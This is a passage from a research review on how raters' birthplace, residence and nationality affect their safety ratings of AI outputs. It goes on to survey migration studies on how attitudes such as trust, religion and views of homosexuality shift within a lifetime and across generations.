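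In PRISM, birth zone still improves the model after the same controls (*p* = 0.012; AIC falls by 4.0). Saakyan and colleagues didn't run the residence model with those controls, so even there it isn't known whether birth zone still narrowly outperforms residence.

### Other evidence on the same question

No other study appears to have compared birth, residence and nationality as predictors of safety ratings. *D3CODE* (2024), which describes the D3 data, groups raters either by the region where they live or by the similarity of their moral values, so it doesn't compare residence with birthplace. Kirk and colleagues used birth region to describe location when they studied what PRISM participants talked about, but they didn't compare it with residence.

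CulturalFrames could provide one more test, since some of its raters are emigrants. But because of its nested design, an analyst would have to compare emigrants with people who stayed, one country at a time, and each comparison would include few emigrants.

In the other datasets, D3, DICES-990 and Severity, residence is the only cultural variable, and the zone where raters live does predict their ratings even after controlling for the available demographics. But most of these raters were presumably also born where they live, so the result could reflect birthplace rather than residence.

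### How much of the difference between raters culture explains

A variable can make a statistically significant improvement to a model and still explain very little of the difference between raters. Saakyan and colleagues measure how much of the difference in raters' strictness a variable accounts for by the percentage fall in rater variance when it is added to the model. In PRISM, adding birth zone reduces rater variance from 139.7 to 137.7, a fall of 1.4%. The table gives this fall for all eight datasets, and its last column shows whether zone improves a model that already includes demographics.

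| Dataset | Variable used for zone | Demographics alone | Zone alone | Zone added to demographics | *p* for adding zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Birth | 8.9% | 2.6% | None | 0.581 |
| CulturalFrames | Birth | 4.4% | 18.4% | 18.5% | <0.001 |
| PRISM | Birth | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.012 |
| DICES-990 | Residence | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% | 0.005 |
| NLPositionality | Longest residence | 10.5% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.271 |
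| D3 | Residence | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% | <0.001 |
| CREHate | Nationality | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.008 |
| Severity | Residence | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% | <0.001 |

On average, zone alone accounts for 5.1% of rater variance and demographics alone for 5.2%. Zone still accounts for 4.6% after controlling for demographics, and the improvement from adding it is significant in six of the eight datasets. Culture and demographics therefore seem to explain about the same amount of variance, with little overlap.

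However, the average for zone is much higher because of CulturalFrames, where the nested design mixes differences between raters with differences between images. Without that dataset, the average is 3.2% for zone alone and 2.7% for zone added to demographics. Comparing rows is also not a sound way to rank the country variables, because the datasets differ in their tasks, countries and raters.

Nationality is an especially weak predictor in CREHate, perhaps partly because of how the countries were grouped. The dataset's five nationalities fall into only two cultural zones. When Saakyan and colleagues regrouped the same raters by quadrant of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which produced three groups, nationality became a significant predictor (*p* = 0.002) and accounted for 2.3% of rater variance instead of 0.4%.

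Differences in strictness account for only part of the variation in ratings. Some images are worse than others, and people also respond to particular images in ways that neither their general strictness nor the image's average score predicts. Birth zone accounts for only about 0.5% of all the variation in DIVE ratings. More detailed descriptions of raters also leave most of the variation unexplained. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 24 predictors built from traits such as education, politics, religiosity and experience of online abuse, and from combinations of these traits, together explained 6.9% of the variance in harm ratings, although 22 of them were statistically significant.

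Group differences can matter to a developer even when they explain only a small share of the variance. In DICES-990, the odds of calling a conversation unsafe were nearly three times as high for raters living in India as for those living in the United States. For a conversation that experts considered benign, the model's estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating is about one in nine for a typical rater in the United States and slightly more than one in four for a typical rater in India. Zone explains only 7.6% of rater variance in this dataset because individuals within each country differ even more. A developer who replaced a pool of raters in the United States with one in India would see many more conversations called unsafe, but couldn't reliably guess a person's country from their ratings.

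Culture may also change how other attributes, such as gender, affect ratings. D3 was the only dataset where this effect was statistically clear, and the only one whose recruiters balanced age and gender within each zone. Compared with men of the same age group, women in D3 gave offensiveness scores that were 0.26 points higher among raters living in the English-Speaking zone and 0.28 points lower among those living in the Confucian zone. A pool drawn from only one of these zones, even with equal numbers of men and women, would have shown a gender difference that doesn't hold everywhere.

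### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many individual safety decisions would change with a different rater pool, which averages across a whole dataset don't show. They counted culturally sensitive items, defined as those that raters from exactly one quadrant of the map would judge unsafe. If a developer left that quadrant out, the item would pass as safe.

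The calculation starts with the ratings from each quadrant. In most datasets, any rating above the lowest counts as "unsafe". A quadrant needs at least three ratings of the item, and its raters can't all have the same gender or age group (or ethnicity, where the data allow this check). The method then estimates the probability that a majority of people in the quadrant would find the item unsafe. It begins by treating every possible unsafe rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the actual votes. If *p* is that probability for item *j* and quadrant *q*, the sensitivity score is

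$$S_{jq} = p_{jq} \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - p_{jq'})$$

A quadrant's score for an item is the probability that the quadrant would call the item unsafe while every other quadrant with enough ratings would call it safe. An item counts as culturally sensitive if the score is above 0.5.

All five raters in the traditional, self-expressive quadrant voted that the comment about the Roman Catholic Church was harmful, which gives a probability of 0.98 that most people in that quadrant would agree. All eight raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant voted the other way, which gives a probability of 0.002 that most people there would consider it harmful. If these were the only quadrants with enough ratings, the score would be 0.98 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

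By this definition, 13.9% of usable items were culturally sensitive in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate, 10.9% in D3 and 3.0% in Severity. NLPositionality had only nine usable items, and one qualified. The six rates average 10.5%, which is the basis for the estimate that roughly 10% of items are culturally sensitive. Raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the average to 3.4%, and raising it to 0.9 lowers the average to 0.4%.

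The drop is so steep because many items only just pass the lower threshold. Suppose two quadrants have three ratings each. If all three raters in one quadrant and one in the other say "unsafe", the score is 0.64 and the item counts as sensitive. If one of the three unanimous raters changes their mind, the score falls to 0.47 and the item no longer counts as sensitive.

With groups this small, chance alone can produce sensitive items. If every rater in both quadrants were equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe", there would be no cultural difference, but the method would still flag 22% of items at the 0.5 threshold and 3% at 0.7. This is close to the worst case, since real quadrants often have more raters and many items are less evenly contested. But Saakyan and colleagues don't report how many items their method would flag if they shuffled the raters between quadrants at random, so readers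 can't tell how much of the 10% is noise.

Two of the datasets have more ratings per item, which allows a partial check. Severity has about 740 for each topic, and only two of its 66 topics qualified. DICES-990 has about 52 for each conversation, divided between two countries, and 7.5% of its conversations still qualified at the 0.7 threshold, the highest rate of any dataset. Some of the disagreement between quadrants is therefore probably real, but how common it is depends heavily on the material. Rastogi and colleagues chose DIVE's 1,000 images from over 6,000, favouring those that had divided earlier raters, so a developer checking ordinary images should expect fewer sensitive ones.

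The estimate is also a share of all usable items, not the share of unsafe items that a developer would miss. If half the items in a dataset are unsafe and 10% of all items are judged unsafe by exactly one quadrant, those items make up a fifth of the unsafe items. A developer who left out one quadrant would miss only the items that quadrant alone judged unsafe. Across the six datasets, more than half of the sensitive items were judged unsafe only by raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries, so leaving out this quadrant would miss the most unsafe items.

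A rater's quadrant depends on the country variable, just as their zone does. DIVE contains 85 images that only raters born in traditional, survival-oriented countries judged unsafe. All the raters live in Britain or the United States, which are outside that quadrant. If Saakyan and colleagues had grouped the raters by residence, the quadrant would have been empty and they would have found none of these images.

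## How attitudes change within a migrant's lifetime

In PRISM, birthplace predicted harm scores slightly better than residence did, but nobody has counted how many of its raters had moved between cultural zones. Political scientists and economists have much larger surveys of migrants, which can show how far an adult's attitudes move towards those of a new country and roughly how long this takes. These surveys cover trust, religion, homosexuality or redistribution rather than chatbot replies, so they are only indirect evidence about how a rater will judge harm.

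### The double comparison

Only migrants can show whether origin or residence shapes an attitude, because for everyone else the two are the same country. Researchers need to compare migrants with both the people who stayed in the country of origin and the natives of the new country. For example, origin matters more than residence if the answers of Bangladeshis in Britain are closer to those of people in Bangladesh than to those of people born in Britain, and less if the reverse is true.

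A regression can make both comparisons at once for many pairs of countries:

$$Y_{ijk} = c + a\,O_j + b\,D_k + \boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}\mathbf{X}_i + u_j + w_k + e_{ijk}$$

Here *Y* is the attitude of person *i*, who left country *j* and lives in country *k*. *O* and *D* are the average attitudes in the origin and destination countries, and *c* is a constant. **X** contains individual characteristics such as age, gender and education, and **γ** contains their effects. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, migrants' attitudes follow only the destination's average. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, moving has made no difference.

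The terms *u* and *w* make this a cross-classified model. Each migrant belongs to an origin group and a destination group, and neither group is nested in the other, since Bangladeshis live in many countries and Britain's migrants come from many. The term *u* covers what migrants from one origin share that the origin's average attitude doesn't explain, *w* does the same for a destination, and *e* covers the rest. Like the rater term in Saakyan and colleagues' models, *u* keeps the analysis from counting 500 Bangladeshi migrants as 500 independent pieces of evidence about the effect of Bangladesh's average attitude.

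Helliwell, Wang and Xu (2014), in *How Durable are Social Norms?*, estimated a version without *u* and *w* using the Gallup World Poll, which asked people in 132 countries whether most people can be trusted or whether you have to be careful. Across about 194,000 migrants and non-migrants, *b* was 0.776 and *a* was 0.225. Being a migrant lowered trust by a further 0.022, regardless of the countries of origin and residence.

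In Bangladesh 11.5% of people said that most people can be trusted, compared with 35.8% in Britain. This difference of 24.3 percentage points is the origin gap. The model predicts that a Bangladeshi migrant in Britain will be 7.7 points less trusting than a native of the same age, gender, education and marital status. Of this, 5.5 points come from the origin gap (0.225 × 24.3) and 2.2 points from being a migrant. The migrant's predicted trust level is therefore about 28%, roughly two-thirds of the way from Bangladesh's level to Britain's.

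The coefficient *a* also describes differences between migrants from different countries who live in the same place. Vietnam's average is 29.0%, so the model predicts that a Vietnamese migrant in Britain will be about four points more trusting than a Bangladeshi one.

### Trust, generosity and confidence in institutions

Helliwell and colleagues then limited the model to migrants and extended it to other attitudes. Destination mattered more than origin every time, but the size of the origin effect varied widely.

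| Attitude | Effect of destination average (*b*) | Effect of origin average (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in people, all migrants | 0.783 | 0.233 |
| Trust, migrants from lower-trust to higher-trust countries | 0.751 | 0.480 |
| Trust, migrants from higher-trust to lower-trust countries | 0.677 | 0.197 |
| Giving to charity in the past month, adjusted for income | 0.866 | 0.091 |
| Confidence in courts | 0.946 | 0.015 |
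| Confidence in police | 0.923 | 0.029 |
| Confidence in national government | 0.958 | 0.003 |

The origin country's effect on migrants' trust is a little under a third of the destination country's. For donations, it is about a tenth. For confidence in institutions, and for four other questions about corruption and the safety of business property, the origin effect is indistinguishable from zero. A Bangladeshi in London who is asked about the police is presumably thinking of the Metropolitan Police. Helliwell and colleagues use the lack of an origin effect on these questions to rule out the explanation that trust persists because migrants are slow to notice their new surroundings.

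The one-third figure combines people who moved to more trusting countries with people who moved to less trusting ones. The first group kept more of their origin's attitude, and Helliwell and colleagues infer that trust is harder to build than to destroy. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). If it is real, it would matter for Rehana and Kamal, who both moved to countries more trusting than Bangladesh.

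Migrants can differ from natives even when the origin effect is zero. Migrants were 3.7 points more likely than natives of the country they live in to have confidence in the courts, and 4.6 points more likely to have confidence in the government. These gaps don't depend on how people in the migrants' countries of origin view their own courts and governments.

The margins of error for *a* may be too narrow, because Helliwell and colleagues allowed for similarities among people living in the same country but not among people from the same origin. The poll also didn't record when people migrated, so the coefficients are averages over people who arrived last month and people who arrived 40 years ago, and can't show whether anybody changed.

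### Moral values and the midpoint

Attitudes to sex, gender and religion are probably closer to what safety raters judge than trust in strangers is. *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Inglehart and Norris, 2009) compared these attitudes using data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart from 1981 to 2007. The origins were 20 countries where Muslims are the largest religious group, and the destinations were 22 Western countries with Protestant or Catholic majorities. The questions about sexual liberalisation asked whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified. The last column below is calculated from the paper's group averages.

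| Scale (0–100) | Muslims in origin countries | Muslims in Western countries | Christians in Western countries | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 82.5 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 32% |
| Democratic values | 70.8 | 75.4 | 81.3 | 44% |
| Sexual liberalisation | 23.6 | 37.1 | 50.4 | 50% |
| Gender equality | 57.0 | 75.3 | 82.2 | 73% |

Inglehart and Norris describe Muslim migrants as roughly midway between origin and destination. That is right for sexual liberalisation and a fair average of the four scales, but results vary widely between scales. Inglehart and Norris had expected political values, which people form later in life, to change more readily than values about religion and gender roles. Religious values were the most persistent of the four, but Western Muslims were much closer to their neighbours on gender equality than on democracy.

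These figures are weaker evidence of change within a migrant's lifetime than they first appear. The survey identified Muslims by religion rather than birthplace, so the middle group includes Muslims who, like Tania, never migrated. The origin column averages countries as different as Saudi Arabia, Albania and Mali instead of matching each migrant to the country they left. The comparison with Western Christians leaves out Westerners with no religion. Including them would probably lower the Western average for religious values, and Western Muslims would then have covered a smaller share of the gap between the origin countries and the West.

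Natives' attitudes are also changing, so migrants can change a good deal and still be no closer to the people around them. Inglehart and Norris found that younger Western Muslims were more liberal about sex than older ones, but that the gap between young and old was much larger among other Westerners.

### Attitudes that leave the range

A model with only the terms *a* and *b* tends to place migrants somewhere between their two countries. *Change in migrants' political attitudes* (Krejcova, Kostelka and Sauger, 2025) argues that this is wrong for some attitudes. It distinguishes polity-specific attitudes, which depend on national context, from transnational attitudes, which the experience of migrating may itself transform. Its data contain nearly 380,000 observations from 104 countries of origin and 28 destinations, and cover attitudes to redistribution, homosexuality, European integration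 and immigration.

Migrants differ from the populations of both their sending and receiving countries in more than their attitudes. To account for this, Krejcova and colleagues constructed two "counterfactual locals" for each group of migrants, one in each country. They then used panel data, in which the same people answer more than once, to see how attitudes developed.

Migrants' views on redistribution and homosexuality lay between those of their origin and host countries and moved towards the host country's over time. Their views on immigration and European integration did not follow this pattern, because migrants supported both more strongly than locals in either country. For these two issues, the equation needs an extra term for being a migrant, like the one Helliwell and colleagues included for trust. Here the term is large enough to put migrants outside the range between the two countries.

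Migrant raters may find an output that insults immigrants more harmful than people in Bangladesh or Britain would, in which case neither a "Bangladeshi" nor a "British" label would describe these raters well. This is an extrapolation from views on policy to ratings of harm, but for this kind of content it seems safer than assuming that a migrant's judgment lies between those of the two countries.

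### Who chooses to leave

Migrants may differ from people who stayed even if nobody's attitudes have changed, because those who leave a conservative country may already have been more liberal than their neighbours. Inglehart and Norris think it rather likely that this self-selection explains part of their result.

*Attitudes towards homosexuality amongst recent Polish Migrants in Western Europe* (Röder and Lubbers, 2015) tested this by surveying 1,056 Poles in Ireland and 874 in the Netherlands very soon after they moved, and comparing them with people interviewed in Poland. All were asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and answered on a five-point scale where 5 was the most accepting.

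Migrants tend to be younger and better educated than stayers and to come from towns, all of which are associated with more liberal views. Röder and Lubbers therefore used propensity score matching. A statistical model uses characteristics such as age, gender, education, marital status and home region to estimate each person's chance of being a migrant, and the researcher pairs each migrant with a stayer who had a similar chance. Differences that remain within the pairs can't be due to those characteristics.

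Poles in Ireland averaged 3.67, compared with 3.46 for matched Poles who had stayed in Poland. In the Netherlands, the more liberal of the two destinations, migrants averaged 3.87 and their matched stayers 3.44. Matching on religion as well narrowed the differences only slightly. The 395 people who had arrived in Ireland within the past month already averaged 3.69, and a month is hardly long enough for life in Ireland to have changed their attitudes. It seems that more liberal Poles were more likely to leave, and that the most liberal were more likely to choose the Netherlands.

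Self-selection of this kind can look just like acculturation. Among people under 40, 54% in Poland and 86% in Ireland agreed with the statement. Of the newly arrived Poles, who were younger than Poles in general, 69% agreed. That is nearly halfway between the two countries, so an analyst who didn't know when they had arrived might conclude that living in Ireland had changed their attitudes. In the equation, selection by destination inflates *b*, because the model counts attitudes that migrants brought with them as effects of the new country.

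Krejcova and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found that people who intended to migrate, and people in panel studies who later did, had attitudes similar to those of stayers. Both results can be right, because Poles could move freely within the European Union and choose among its members, so personal taste could affect who went where more than it can among refugees or people who need work visas. Krejcova and colleagues' finding is the better default because it covers many more countries. But a developer who recruits Poles in Amsterdam to represent Poland should expect them to be more liberal on this subject than people in Poland, even when they have just arrived.

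### Following the same people

A panel study deals with self-selection more directly because it compares each migrant's answers with their own earlier ones. Röder and Lubbers reinterviewed 405 of the Poles in Ireland and 355 of those in the Netherlands about 15 months after the first interviews. Among people who took part twice, the average stayed at 3.71 in Ireland but fell from 3.90 to 3.78 in the Netherlands, away from the Dutch average.

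Although these averages were steady, more than half of the migrants gave a different answer the second time, some more accepting and some less. Part of this must be noise, because people don't always choose the same point on a five-point scale even when their opinion hasn't changed. But those who followed more Irish or Dutch media, and those who worked or studied, became more accepting relative to the others. Contact with other Poles and use of Polish media made no clear difference. Time in a country may matter mainly through what a person does there, which a date of arrival doesn't record.

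*Acculturation Among Newly Arrived Immigrants in Sweden*, a conference abstract, describes a larger panel of 1,209 immigrants from 111 countries. They answered questions on 34 issues, including gender equality and sexual and reproductive rights, in 2021 and again in 2024. According to the preliminary findings, their opinions shifted modestly in a socially liberal direction, and shifted further on issues where native Swedes held more liberal views.

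This second finding is better evidence of acculturation. Migrants might have become more liberal in general anywhere, but a shift that follows Swedish opinion issue by issue is harder to explain without Swedish influence. The study still lacks half of the double comparison because it has no group of people who stayed in the 111 countries of origin. If opinion in those countries was shifting on the same issues, some of that change would be wrongly attributed to Sweden.

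### Why studies of years of residence disagree

Most research on the pace of change lacks panel data, so it compares recent arrivals with longer-settled migrants, using surveys that interview different people each time. Two working papers show how much the estimated pace depends on the details of the study. They share an author, and both use the European Social Survey, which runs every two years, to study the same five issues in the same 16 Western European countries.

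*The Evolution of First-Generation Immigrants' Political Preferences in Western Europe* (Gonnot, 2020) found that after 20 years of residence, the gap between migrants' and natives' attitudes was about 40% smaller on gay rights, immigration, European unification and trust in parliament. On redistribution, migrants' attitudes matched natives' after five to ten years.

*Cultural Transmission and Political Attitudes* (Gonnot and lo Polito, 2023) found no statistically significant convergence between migrants' and natives' views on gay rights or European integration. On redistribution, migrants moved away from natives. On a scale from 0 to 1, new arrivals were 0.017 more favourable to it than natives, but those who had stayed for 11 to 20 years were 0.030 less favourable. The shift is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Views on immigration converged fully within 20 years, and the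 gap in trust in parliament shrank by more than 80%.

The later paper corrects for two problems that can produce false convergence. One is age at arrival. The survey interviews only people aged 15 and over, so someone who arrived at age five can't appear in it until they have been in the country for ten years. Of migrants who arrived before 15, 86% had at least ten years' residence, compared with 60% of all migrants. The long-resident group therefore contains many people who went to school in the new country, and their attitudes make adults appear to change more than they do. Gonnot and lo Polito removed everyone who arrived before age 15.

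The other problem is that people who arrived in different years may have differed from the start. Suppose 80% of natives support gay rights, and that on arrival 70% of migrants who came in 1995 did, and 60% of those who came in 2015. If nobody changes their mind, a 2016 survey will find a gap of 10 points for the long-settled and 20 for the newcomers, and the gap will seem to have halved in two decades. Gonnot and lo Polito included terms for three periods of arrival and found that the most recent arrivals were more conservative than natives on gay rights, after controlling for background.

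These corrections reduced the sample from 23,880 migrants to 10,092. Year of arrival and years of residence are almost the same variable for people who came long ago, so the two can be separated only for more recent migrants. Gonnot and lo Polito therefore kept only people who had arrived after 1995 and had stayed for less than 20 years. They describe the remaining effects on gay rights as sizeable but not significant. With a smaller sample and shorter stays, a slow change could easily go undetected. In their full sample, the gap on gay rights narrowed by about half of its average size among people with more than 20 years' residence, although that group still includes childhood arrivals and earlier cohorts.

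The Swedish evidence is also consistent with slow, partial change. *The Attitudes and Values of Migrants*, from SNS, the publisher of Hammar (2021), reports that the gap between migrants and natives in Sweden narrowed more slowly on religion, social trust, homosexuality, abortion and divorce than on other values. On these five topics, the gap fell by roughly half.

Redistribution needs a different explanation, because Krejcova and colleagues compared migrants with locals in both countries, while Gonnot and lo Polito measured the average gap between all migrants and all natives. An average gap can hide convergence. If one group of migrants starts 10 points above natives and another, equally large, starts 10 points below, and both move halfway towards natives, each group has converged but the average gap is still zero. Migrants' support for redistribution was close to natives' on arrival, so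 there was little average gap to close. The later drift may have another cause. Gonnot and lo Polito suggest that experience of discrimination in access to welfare makes migrants less willing to support it.

The two teams also disagree about attitudes to immigration. Gonnot and lo Polito found that migrants become as restrictive as natives, while Krejcova and colleagues found that they stay more welcoming. One reason may be the wording of the question. Gonnot and lo Polito used answers about admitting people of the same race or ethnic group as most of the country's population, a group many migrants don't belong to. Attitudes may also be changing over time. Pardo and Sardoschau (2026) cite recent surveys and election results in which migrant voters have become more sceptical of immigration.

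Departures also complicate any study that doesn't follow the same people over time. On average, close to half of a group of migrants in Europe has left the host country within ten years of arriving. If those who feel least at home leave first, the remaining group will resemble natives more each year, even if nobody's attitudes change. Gonnot and lo Polito estimated how strong this pattern would have to be to explain their results, and considered that explanation unlikely.

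The studies on homosexuality contradict each other less than their headline findings suggest. Adults who migrate probably do move towards the host country's attitudes, but the change is modest over three years and hard to detect within 20, and a substantial gap remains after that. Migrants' views on redistribution depend more on their origin and host countries than on time alone.

### Age at arrival

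Excluding childhood arrivals visibly changed the results on gay rights, which raises the question of whether people stop absorbing a new culture after a certain age. *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation* (Cheung, Chudek and Heine, 2011) used a questionnaire to measure how strongly immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver identified with Canadian and with Hong Kong culture. The 232 participants had arrived at ages from infancy to 50, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Younger Immigrants Adjust to a New Culture Faster Than Do Older Immigrants*.

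People who had lived in Canada longer identified more strongly with Canadian culture, but only if they had immigrated before the age of about 14 or 15. If the same were true of moral attitudes, years of residence would be worth recording for people who arrived as children but nearly useless for everyone else.

Later work by the same researchers has weakened the case for a sharp cut-off. Chudek, Cheung and Heine (2015) repeated the test online with 569 immigrants to the United States from a wider range of backgrounds. People who had arrived younger were again more acculturated, as were people who had lived there longer, but the researchers found no comparable window after which more time in the country stopped making a difference. In his thesis, *A potential developmental barrier for immigrants?*, Cheung describes the evidence for a sensitive period as mixed.

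These studies also measured identification, and a person can feel thoroughly Canadian while keeping their parents' views on divorce, so the Swedish panel is a better guide to attitudes. If its preliminary findings hold up, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that opinions are fixed after childhood. Krejcova and colleagues also regard their results as strong evidence that adults' politics can change. It is reasonable to conclude that people who arrive younger change more, but that change does not stop at a particular age. Mesoudi's cut-off at 14 for the first generation is a sensible convention, but 12 or 16 would work about as well.

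The effects of age at arrival, years of residence and present age are hard to separate because the first two add up to the third. Rehana came to London at 21 and has lived there for 29 years, so she is 50. Any 50-year-old who arrived younger must also have lived there longer. A researcher can compare people who match on any one of the three, but can't hold two constant and vary the third. Every estimate of the separate effects therefore relies on some assumption, for example that present age affects attitudes in the same way among migrants as among natives.

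### What the two dates add to country of birth

Grouping raters by country of birth puts everyone born in Bangladesh in one group. Asking raters when they first came to live in their present country, as the European Social Survey has done since 2010, would allow that group to be divided by years of residence and, using each rater's age, by age at arrival.

The evidence applies differently to three hypothetical Londoners born in Bangladesh. The first arrived last year at the age of 30. Her country of birth still describes most of her moral attitudes better than her country of residence does, although she may never have been typical of Bangladesh. The second, Rehana, has lived in Britain for 29 years. Based on the survey evidence, she would be close to British natives in her confidence in institutions, most of the way towards them in trusting strangers, and perhaps halfway on homosexuality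 or divorce. The third came at six and is now 30. Grouping him with Tania would probably misrepresent him less than grouping him with the woman who arrived last year.

The same distinction could affect the comparison of birthplace and residence in safety data. Saakyan and colleagues' models include neither date, so they estimate a single residence effect for newcomers and long-settled migrants. Suppose newcomers' ratings have moved 10% of the way towards those of their new country, and long-settled migrants' ratings have moved 60%. If four in five migrants in the data are newcomers, the average shift is 20%. Residence then looks unimportant, even though it matters more than birthplace for the long-settled fifth. If most migrants in PRISM are newcomers, its result for residence may not hold for people like Rehana.

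Neither date would make individual raters predictable. In Helliwell and colleagues' data, both countries' averages, age, gender, marital status and education together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust among migrants. Years of residence would presumably raise that figure somewhat, but the attitudes of the Poles who had arrived in Dublin in the same month were already changing in different directions a year later.

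## How attitudes change across generations, and which persist

Every country variable in the eight safety datasets would classify Tania as British, but both her parents came from Bangladesh, and she may have picked up some of their attitudes growing up. In the studies Mesoudi reviewed, migrants' children had sometimes moved more than halfway from their parents' attitudes to those of the surrounding society, but the speed varied widely even within one community. Among US-born Tongan Americans, for example, the ranking of family lines changed greatly, while sibling adoption hardly changed.

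### How attitudes pass from person to person

*How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?* (Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain, 2016), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, distinguishes three ways people acquire attitudes. Vertical transmission is learning from parents, oblique transmission is learning from other older people, such as teachers, and horizontal transmission is learning from peers. Mesoudi and colleagues also count learning from the mass media as horizontal. Tania, for example, might have come to think divorce is shameful vertically from her mother, obliquely from a teacher or horizontally from a school friend.

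How attitudes are passed on affects how fast a community changes. If children learned only from their parents, and all families were equally large, each attitude would keep its share of the population from one generation to the next. Learning from peers, or horizontal transmission, can spread or remove an attitude within a single generation. It is especially likely to reduce minority attitudes if people are conformist, which Mesoudi defines as copying the most common behaviour at a rate higher than its frequency. If 70% of the people around a conformist learner hold an attitude, the learner has a more than 70% chance of adopting it.

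Researchers classify the routes of cultural transmission differently. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2014), in *Culture*, treat oblique transmission as part of horizontal transmission. Mesoudi and colleagues group schooling with peers but other relatives with parents, so they class an aunt's influence as vertical, whereas Giavazzi and colleagues class it as horizontal.

### When a child keeps the family's attitude

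Giavazzi and colleagues, who are economists, built a model of why some attitudes last longer than others. In the model, each attitude has two versions, one held by a migrant minority and one by the majority. Children of migrants learn the minority version at home and then decide whether to switch to the majority version.

The child meets members of the minority with probability *q*, which is below one half, and members of the majority otherwise. Dealing with someone who shares the child's attitude yields a benefit *V*. A child who keeps the minority attitude loses a fraction θ<sub>M</sub> of that benefit when dealing with the majority. A child who switches loses a smaller fraction, θ<sub>m</sub>, when dealing with the minority. The expected benefits of keeping and switching are

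$$U_{\text{keep}} = qV + (1-q)(1-\theta_M)V$$

$$U_{\text{switch}} = q(1-\theta_m)V + (1-q)V - d\tau - z$$

The last two terms are the cost of switching. The parents' effort to teach their own attitude is τ, and *d* is how much each unit of that effort adds to the cost. The term *z* is a personal cost that differs from child to child. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the child switches if

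$$(1-q)\theta_M V - q\theta_m V \geq d\tau + z$$

The left side is the net gain from fitting in. If *z* is spread evenly between a lowest value and a highest value, the share of children who switch is

$$P = \frac{(1-q)\theta_M V - q\theta_m V - d\tau - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1.

Parents choose τ in advance, without knowing their child's *z*. They get satisfaction φ if the child keeps the family's attitude, but they also care about the child's own welfare, with weight β. Their best choice satisfies

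$$c\tau + \beta d P = \frac{\phi d}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

The left side represents the downsides of a little more teaching, which are the parents' effort, weighted by *c*, and a harder life for a child who switches anyway. The right side represents the benefit, a better chance that the child will keep the attitude. When fitting in brings a large gain, more children will switch, so caring parents teach less. Parents teach more if the attitude matters a great deal to them (a large φ).

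An attitude should disappear quickly if adopting the majority's view makes everyday dealings much easier, and should persist if the gain is small or parents care a great deal about passing it on. Giavazzi and colleagues expect attitudes about trust to change quickly, because trusting people can cooperate with more of those they meet. They expect attitudes about religion, sexual morality, abortion and politics to persist.

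To illustrate how large the difference can become, suppose, with invented numbers, that *z* ranges from 0 to 10. For trust, the gain from fitting in is 5 and parents' teaching adds 1 to the difficulty of switching, so 40% of children switch. For premarital sex, the gain is 2.5 and teaching adds 2, so 5% switch. If those rates held for the three steps from the first generation to the fourth, 78% of families would have changed their attitude to trust, but only 14% their attitude to premarital sex.

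The model also suggests that where a family lives affects whether its children switch. In a later version of the paper, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2017) let segregation raise the chance of meeting other members of the minority. People of Bangladeshi descent were 2.7% of London's population in 2011, but 32% of the population of Tower Hamlets, an east London borough. If *V* is 10, θ<sub>M</sub> is 0.3 and θ<sub>m</sub> is 0.2 for premarital sex, the gain is 3 − 5*q*. In that case, with the same amount of teaching, about 9% of children would switch if they met Londoners at random, but none would if they met only people from Tower Hamlets at random.

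The model's weakness is that nobody has measured the gains. Giavazzi and colleagues use premarital sex to illustrate how a minority attitude can put someone at a disadvantage. Where couples usually live together before marriage, a young person who rejects premarital sex may struggle to find a partner. By that reasoning, attitudes to premarital sex should change quickly. The model is useful for thinking about persistence, but it can fit more than one ranking of attitudes.

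### Four generations in the United States

Giavazzi and colleagues used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to see which attitudes persist across generations. The 2016 revision of their paper covers 24 attitudes and seven origin groups: British, German, Irish, Italian, Mexican, Polish and Scandinavian. People named the country their ancestors came from, and those who named several said which they felt closest to.

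Giavazzi and colleagues approximated a single line of descent instead of comparing today's immigrants with today's great-grandchildren of immigrants, because an Italian who emigrated in 1900 grew up in a different Italy from one who emigrated in 1970. The first generation was born from 1892 onwards, the second between 1917 and 1941, the third between 1942 and 1966, and the fourth from 1967. The second-generation Italians in the survey are people of the right age to be the children of its first-generation Italians, not their actual children.

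For each group and generation, a regression estimated how far attitudes were from the American norm among people of similar age, education, income, religion and so on. The norm was the average attitude of people of European descent whose families had been in the country for at least four generations. A group counted as having converged if

$$|\text{gap in later generation}| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\text{gap in first generation}|$$

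If the first generation was 20 points less trusting than the norm, its descendants counted as having converged if they were within 10 points of the norm, above or below.

The table shows the share of groups that had converged, averaged over the questions in each category. The last column shows the results of a check that reran the regression without adjusting for education, income, work, marital status and number of children.

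| Attitudes | By second generation | By fourth generation | By fourth, fewer adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (trust, fairness, helpfulness) | 33% | 81% | 81% |
| Family | 43% | 67% | 64% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% | 79% |
| Religion | 46% | 60% | 57% |
| Abortion | 50% | 57% | 79% |
| Whether success comes from work or luck | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual behaviour | 43% | 43% | 71% |
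| Role of government and political views | 43% | 38% | 52% |

Cooperation had changed the least by the second generation but the most by the fourth. Someone who studied only migrants' children would have concluded that trust is among the most persistent attitudes. Views on sexual behaviour and government did not shift in this way after the second generation.

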